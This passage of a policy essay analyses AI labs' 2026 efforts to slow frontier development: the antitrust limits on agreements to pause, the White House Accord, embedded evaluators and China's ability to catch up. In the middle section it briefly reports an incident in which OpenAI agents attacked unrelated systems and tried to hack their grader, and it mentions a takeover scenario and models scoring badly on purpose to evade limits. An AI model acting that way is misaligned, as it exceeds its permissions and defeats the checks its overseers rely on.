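A pause in training is a stronger test than a delayed release, because a lab can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic disclosed it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. It was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial".

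The industry's recent leads have lasted months, so by that measure he has a point. The delay also goes beyond Anthropic's framework, which doesn't require the company to stop when rivals are close. It is too early to know whether any competitor will respond with its own delay.

OpenAI also claims it can stop. In a September post on its use of AI in research, it wrote that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This specifies who would decide on a pause, but includes no example of one. To count as evidence for the race to the top, a pause in training at OpenAI would need a known length, a safety reason and some sign that a rival's example had influenced it.

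#### Moonshot's missing data

The Chinese lab Moonshot put safety ahead of a higher benchmark score when it developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The choice suits a lab that publishes its models' weights. Once people can download a model, its developer can't withdraw it. Users can also remove a model's refusal to help with hacking more easily than they can teach it what it never learned. But 81% is far above the 33% that Moonshot's previous model scored, so the removal slowed the growth of a dangerous ability without stopping it.

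It is also unclear who Moonshot was following, if anyone. Anthropic had published experiments in 2025 on filtering information about weapons out of training data, so Moonshot could have been imitating it. Moonshot may equally have wanted to avoid trouble with governments or reassure business customers. Outside pressure can improve safety in all of these ways, but only imitating a competitor is a race to the top in Amodei's sense.

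#### Whether the example is worth the speed

Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A leading company can influence others more, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Each strong model from Anthropic shows rivals what is possible and gives their investors a reason to spend more.

Mowshowitz bases his objection on this admission. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. That might be acceptable if the best current safety practice were nearly good enough, but he thinks it is "woefully inadequate". The index's reviewers seem to agree, since they gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety. A small improvement in every lab's safeguards therefore does not make up for having less time to solve the harder problem.

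He adds that a company can set an example without leading. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could get much of the benefit while pushing the frontier less.

A lab that fell to second place could probably still recruit and publish safety research. A good alignment technique is just as useful to OpenAI if the lab that invented it has a slightly weaker model. But withholding a model protects people only if nobody else offers an equivalent. Anthropic could give defenders a head start with Mythos only because it had built the model first. The head start was short. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

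## Market power and antitrust law

Competition between AI labs can weaken safety, but it also keeps prices down and stops any one company from gaining too much power. Antitrust law, which protects competition, may be too weak to keep the AGI race from ending with one or two firms in control, yet strict enough to stop rivals from agreeing to slow down.

### Why a few firms might end up in control

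Training a frontier model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose training costs $5 billion and serving each customer costs another $50 a year. A company with 100 million customers can break even in a year by charging each of them $100, while a company with 10 million has to charge $550. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* that such economies of scale could push the market towards fewer firms, although they described competition at the time as fierce. A RAND study cited in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found that the market has some features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several.

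Chips are another source of concentration. The Dutch company ASML has a near-total monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of those chips. When these chips are scarce, a rich company can order years ahead, but a newcomer may have to wait.

A lab with many users can also learn from their requests and complaints. This advantage seems smaller than the others, since DeepSeek caught up with GPT-4o in 2024 with far fewer users than ChatGPT.

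Labs also depend on cloud companies for computing power. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had gained financial stakes in the labs and some rights to be consulted or to limit what the labs did. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it costly for labs to switch suppliers, leave other developers short of computing power and talent, and give cloud companies confidential information about a competitor.

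Merger law doesn't easily apply to AI partnerships. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 AI partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. But in March 2025 it decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control. Customers can also challenge such agreements in court, as in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a proposed class action alleging that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is anticompetitive.

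Some of the ties between large technology companies and AI developers have loosened. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology stopped being exclusive in April 2026, and Anthropic sells its models through three competing clouds. But Google has invested in Anthropic, so it still earns something when Anthropic wins a customer and has less reason to compete for that customer.

### How much rivalry there is now

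Market shares have not protected the leaders so far. In August 2025, xAI and its sister company X sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had 80% of the market for AI chatbots, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. About a year later, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described Anthropic as beating OpenAI and winning the AI race. Both descriptions can be true, because one company can dominate consumer chatbots while another earns more from businesses, but OpenAI's large share of the consumer market did not secure its lead in the business market.

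The price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 also fell roughly 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 index. Cheaper computing and better software explain much of the drop, but a company without rivals would probably have kept more of the savings.

New firms such as xAI have entered the market, and open-weight models remain close behind the leaders. But entering at the frontier now costs tens of billions of dollars, so a newcomer needs a rich parent company or very patient investors. I would call the market for AI models concentrated but competitive, while the market for chipmaking machines is much closer to a monopoly.

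This rivalry may not last if AI takes over AI research and a short lead begins to grow. Antitrust law would do little about a monopoly won this way. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids companies from gaining or keeping monopoly power by improper means. A company that becomes a monopolist by building a much better product generally doesn't break it. The government would have to prove some other offence, such as contracts that kept rivals from buying chips, which takes a long time. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the trial judge didn't order remedies until September 2025.

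### How courts treat agreements to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification.

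If three labs jointly develop a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and allow it. If the same labs agree not to release any new model before June, a court could treat that as a limit on output and find it illegal without asking whether the delay made anyone safer. Good intentions don't excuse other forbidden agreements either, such as Felstead's example of two labs that set a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research.

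Courts sometimes make exceptions. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because sports teams have to agree on some rules to have any games to sell. Labs could argue that safe AGI also requires common limits, but the comparison is weak because they already sell AI without such an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry, but that they might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would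 mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how labs arrange it. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that labs test their models for dangerous abilities and pause work when a model fails. Felstead assessed the four versions of their scheme.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
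| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when a model fails | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Legal requirement | Labs pause because the law orders them to | None, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

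In the game-theory models, a pause is more likely to hold if each lab can check on the others and respond to cheating. But the commitments, notices and inspections that make a pause credible are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A pause that any lab can drop at will is the safest legally, but rivals have little reason to rely on it.

OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it has a similar problem. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it would need an agreement to assist the rival, and Felstead thinks a court might see that agreement as a limit on output.

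### The lawsuit over the September statements

On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mostly on September 12, when Amodei called for slower progress and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

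The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and that a complaint must include facts that plausibly suggest they agreed. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day may only share an opinion. However, companies can make an illegal agreement in public and without signing anything. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs could present this as a promise to act together at once. OpenAI could answer that he meant showing that its models are safe, which it can do alone.

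The companies can also argue that they were asking for government action. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs seem to accept this, since they say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

If there was an agreement, the court must decide whether it was illegal per se. If it was not, the plaintiffs must show under the rule of reason that it did more harm than good to competition. They must also show that the agreement hurt them, which may be difficult because OpenAI kept making progress, going from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and November. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model looks more like a slowdown, but a company may lawfully delay its own product if it decides independently.

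Winning plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each paid $240 a year and an illegal slowdown made a year's service worth 5% less, their losses would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million. The largest labs could easily afford that. Felstead lists triple damages among the worries for a lab's lawyers, along with years of litigation, follow-on class actions and suits by state governments.

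The case still seems to be at an early stage, with press coverage mostly limited to the filing. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, takes the danger seriously but objects to the companies making the rules themselves. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government mediate between the labs, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October the companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This is a much larger request than a waiver to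 compare what they know about dangerous models, because it would let the labs agree on how fast to improve their products.

The Trump administration uses the phrase "moat-digging" to mean that the leading labs want to protect themselves from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But some senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

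Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". They still propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Karpf also distrusts industry self-regulation. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down.

This suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that froze the labs in their current positions would benefit the leading lab, which could spend less on research without losing customers. But Musk, whose company was not in the lead, also supported Amodei's proposal. Self-interest doesn't show that the danger is invented, but it is a reason to examine what an exemption would allow and who would supervise it.

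Most of the antitrust experts whose anonymous answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the major developers had already shown they lack the right incentives, so the government should regulate AI before harm occurs. But many of the experts wanted antitrust agencies to explain what labs may do under existing law.

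### What labs can do without an exemption

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most such cooperation, including sharing accident reports and building models for safety research.

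The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers extra protection for joint research. Courts must judge the work it covers under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, which in the earlier example would be $120 million instead of $360 million. Joint testing of models would probably qualify. A pause probably wouldn't, because the act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

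Labs can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department answers in a business review letter. A favourable letter would reassure a lab's lawyers, but it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

General guidance could help labs that don't want to ask about each project. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines with "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research when at least three independent groups were doing comparable work. The leading AI labs would probably have been too large to qualify for the first and too few to qualify for the second. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and began considering replacements in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute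 (2026), a free-market group, asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in the new guidelines. The agencies took comments until May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026), but the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance in November.

Congress could also pass a narrow exemption from antitrust law for sharing information. A 2015 cybersecurity law did this for companies that warn one another about attacks, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for dangers from frontier models. The draft covers information and assistance given to reduce such a danger, but it doesn't clearly cover an agreement to stop building models.

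Labs can therefore do much of the talking and testing they want under existing law, though clearer guidance would reassure their lawyers. The law leaves them less room to agree on speed. Felstead considers a law ordering every lab to stop at certain danger thresholds the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. Amodei moved in this direction in November by proposing legislation that would include speed limits.

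### Europe

European Union law is even more explicit about slowing technology. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, such as those that limit "technical development". But the article allows an agreement if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. In principle, companies can use this defence for any kind of agreement, including one that an American court would condemn per se.

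In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making the least efficient washing machines, partly because customers would save on electricity. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between AI labs not to sell models that fail a safety test looks more like the washing-machine case. A general limit on AI research is closer to the diesel case, although its purpose would be to reduce harm. Labs that sell worldwide would have to satisfy both American and European law, so an American waiver wouldn't be enough.

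### Fewer firms or a common limit

In several of the game-theory models, labs race less when there are fewer of them. Gan also considers a version in which each lab spends a smaller share of its computing power on research as the number of labs grows. Total risk still rises in his calibrated cases, because a catastrophe can start in more places. If safety were the only concern, these results might seem to support letting labs merge.

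Under the merger guidelines published in 2023, American regulators would presume that a merger between two of four AI labs with equal market shares harms competition. Regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. The four labs would score 2,500 before the merger and 3,750 after it. Regulators presume harm when a merger raises the score by more than 100 to a total above 1,800.

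I think antitrust agencies should be very reluctant to relax that standard for the sake of safety. If two labs remained, they might still be close rivals and race hard, especially if each had more money to spend. A merger between American labs also wouldn't slow Chinese developers. If only one lab remained, customers would have no alternative, researchers who objected to its safety practices would have no comparable employer to join, and a government that relied on its models might find it hard to punish. A mistaken merger is also difficult to undo.

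A common limit on speed could reduce the danger without reducing the number of firms, but it matters who sets it. The common rule in Gan's model best serves the labs' combined interests, and he notes that it leaves out benefits to consumers and losses to everyone else. Labs that chose a speed by private agreement would have the same incentives. They might go too slowly for a patient who needs a new drug, or too fast for people who would suffer in a catastrophe but own no shares. A legislature can consider both groups, although the labs will lobby it.

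A public rule can still protect the largest firms from competition. If safety audits cost every developer $50 million a year, the expense would be minor for a company with Anthropic's revenue, but a start-up with $100 million in sales would spend half its revenue on them. Lawmakers could avoid much of this disadvantage to smaller firms by applying the strictest requirements only to the most capable models.

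The design of a speed limit on AI development also affects competition. Suppose the leading lab's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and its nearest rival's scores 80. If the law lets each lab improve by at most 10 points a year, the leader can stay 20 points ahead for as long as the law lasts. If the law bars every lab from going above 110 until regulators are satisfied that continuing is safe, the rival has time to catch up. The second rule would be much harder to dismiss as an attempt to protect the leader from competition, and a leading lab that supported it would be giving up a valuable advantage.

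## Attempts to slow down together

By mid-September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said publicly that AI development should slow down. Each could have slowed research at their own company without waiting for the others. But according to Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to hold back without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A commentary on Amodei's September essay quotes Anthropic making a similar argument, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

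Investors add to the pressure. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the four leaders spoke, and that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown might hurt the whole economy. Altman said that weekend safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, but Anthropic went ahead with its own in November.

If all the labs slowed down together, each could keep its place in the race. But each lab would have to know what the others had promised, how to check it and what would happen to a lab that cheated. Most of the attempts in 2026 left at least one of these questions unanswered.

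### The employees' request

On July 28 about 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior executives at Google DeepMind and Meta. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

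The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development but didn't promise to use them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown became necessary. The signatories didn't commit their employers to anything, so there was no commitment to check or breach.

The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Whether labs coordinate depends on what each expects the others to do, and each lab now knew that many of its rivals' senior researchers were worried too. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

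### Four endorsements in one day

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in a post quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had begun to build better AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them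 about the dangers of later ones. He now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

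The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" in a post (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), and Hassabis also agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Altman went a little further, saying that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

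The firm promises made that day were therefore about giving evaluators access, which can help verify a slowdown but does not itself slow development.

### The White House Accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed it. The six companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards.

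The commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* uses the phrase "morally binding". The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

On December 3 the White House gave the companies until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and set January 31, 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there is a common standard to audit against.

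Controls and audits could catch a company that ignores its own safety rules, but they wouldn't stop a company from developing AI as fast as it liked. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Five principles for a law

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei moved from voluntary promises to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants a federal law to contain:

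1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The government could block a release, and could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally.
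3. Every frontier lab would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. A broader limit would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Unlike the earlier attempts, the second principle includes a consequence that a company can't ignore. It also covers models that a lab never sells. If the government could block only commercial releases, a lab could keep its best system for its own research and go on improving it. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily.

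He also described two steps Anthropic had taken alone. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if needed, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

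| | Who is bound | What others can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| September promises | Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit evaluators | Whether the evaluators are there and what they publish | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether they have safety teams and auditors | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | Little, except through evaluators | Bad publicity |
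| November principles, if they become law | Every frontier AI company | Risk assessments, test results and evaluators' findings | The government could block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |

Congress has not passed such a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

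### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to keep the promise about evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

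OpenAI divided the work among more groups, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal, because the lab might have replaced the model described in the report by then.

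Such access could make a promise to slow down believable. For example, METR could check whether Anthropic had waited until January to train its next model, or whether the company had used a new model for capability research on the tenth day. METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle assure each that the other was keeping its promise, without passing on secrets.

The public would still have to take much of this on trust, because redactions like those in METR's October assessment prevent readers from checking the published conclusions.

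Karpf's deeper objection is that bank supervisors have power because a government put them there and can impose heavy fines, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He writes that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that an evaluator who does similar work beside its employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

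That is a good argument against relying on invited evaluators alone, and Amodei seems to have accepted part of it. His third principle would make access compulsory, and his second would give the government the power to act on the evaluators' findings. Neither would settle how to pay evaluators enough to keep them independent.

### What a speed limit would measure

A limit on the pace of AI progress would be harder to enforce than a speed limit on a road, because AI progress has no agreed unit. One supporter of pacing, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had "no idea" how to measure a limit.

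Training compute is the easiest thing to count, since chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity. But if Kaplan is right that most recent progress came from better software, a lab could obey a cap on compute and still improve its models quickly.

Regulators could measure results instead. Test scores are closer to what people care about, but a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, and a lab facing a limit would have a reason to make its model score badly. Pretraining loss, the measure Pachocki favours, stays informative for longer. But it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would not have stopped any of the advance from GPT-4o to o3.

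A third possibility is to limit how AI takes part in AI research. The economist Noah Smith calls whether to do so the biggest question in the pacing debate, in his introduction to an essay by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A ban would be hard to define because researchers already use AI for everything from finishing a line of code to running whole experiments. A waiting period before a lab uses a new model for capability research would be simpler, because an evaluator would need to know only when training finished and when that use began.

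Suppose a lab waits 14 days before using each new model in its research, and that each new model doubles the speed of that research. With the new model, the lab needs 90 days to produce the next one. During the wait, researchers using the old model do as much work as they would in seven days with the new one. The next model then takes 97 days instead of 90, so progress is about 7% slower.

If research speeds up until a new model takes only 30 days, the same seven-day wait stretches that to 37 days and slows progress by 19%. A fixed wait therefore slows progress more as recursive self-improvement gets faster, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it. At the present pace the wait has only a small effect, and Lotz reports that Amodei himself calls it experimental and a small first step.

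### Whether China would catch up

Trump believes that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which leaves little room for slowing down, and Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The worry is that American labs would obey a limit while Chinese labs continued at full speed.

Amodei doesn't dismiss this. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. On this view, American labs can slow down only as far as their lead allows, which is less than it may seem.

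Suppose the lead is four months, which is about how far the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have recently trailed the best closed ones. If both countries would otherwise advance at the same rate, and American labs slow to a fraction f of it, China draws level after this many months:

4 / (1 − f)

| American pace compared with China's | China draws level after | How far behind its old schedule the US is by then |
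|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 16 months | 4 months |
| Half | 8 months | 4 months |
| Zero (a full pause) | 4 months | 4 months |

The last column stays the same because the extra time for safety work before China catches up always equals the lead. A gentler slowdown lets American labs stay ahead for longer, but it doesn't add to that extra time. Amodei hopes for a year or two, so a four-month lead isn't nearly enough by itself.

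Amodei's proposals are partly meant to lengthen the lead. He wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block Chinese companies from renting American data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft and crack down on distillation. Mowshowitz supports these aims and lists three bills in Congress that Amodei backs, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in 2025 that chip controls might delay Chinese developers by only a few months. If they were right, the lead would still be less than a year.

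The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their speed without new American models to learn from. If they rely heavily on distillation and on ideas that American labs have already shown to work, they would slow down too, and the American lead would last longer. That lead may also be larger in unreleased models than in public ones.

The other way to gain a year or two is for China to slow down as well, which is Amodei's third step. The White House has made a small start, which Amodei praises, by setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline is useful in an emergency, but neither country could use it to check how fast the other was developing AI.

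In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in models doesn't obviously lead to military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors. His objections weaken the case for racing regardless of the risks, but they don't show that a large Chinese lead would be safe.

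### Stopping, self-interest and weakness

Coxon's accusation raises the question of why the labs don't stop if they think they are gambling with people's lives. Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits would be delayed, and he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Martin thinks many people in the industry are fatalistic about the technology and expect someone to build whatever can be built.

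The belief that AGI is inevitable is a reason to doubt that one company could prevent it by stopping, but a weaker reason for a company not to slow down. Anthropic's delay proves that a leading lab can give up six weeks, and in Gan's scenario, one lab's restraint still achieved about a quarter as much as a common rule. A lab could also promise to slow down by a stated amount if its rivals did the same. It would lose nothing if they refused, but antitrust law makes such offers risky, as the lawsuit over the September statements shows.

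Other critics suspect that the campaign serves commercial interests. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted by Scientific American, complained that big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all benefited Anthropic, because they would have the government require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale. Karpf would prefer regulators to enforce existing law and hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

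The November essay addresses some of this criticism. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that complying with a new federal law should not protect a company from being sued. A power to block internal models could also hurt the leading lab most, since it probably has the most advanced ones. But Anthropic would meet the other requirements more easily than a smaller company, and Amodei published the principles only after the share sale ended.

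Mowshowitz thinks the plan is much too weak. In his view, Amodei simply asserts that good management and moderate caution can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz says this is roughly true of today's systems, where safeguards solve most problems in practice, but he doesn't expect it to be true of superintelligence. If he is right, a lab could cause a disaster even after evaluators confirmed that it had followed every rule.

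Amodei replies that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A slower pace would help with all three. But he can't yet show that these precautions would be enough for a system smarter than its developers, and nobody can show that they wouldn't be. Since a lab that guesses wrong might not get a second chance, the burden of proof should fall on the side that wants to go ahead. The November principles come close to that position. They would let the government block a model before anyone used it, but only if somebody had found evidence that the risk was unacceptable.

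### Whether anything slowed down

Releases after September 12 show no sign of restraint. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks. All four came out after Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace. The tester Artificial Analysis titled its report *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). One of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored nine points higher on the tester's index than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

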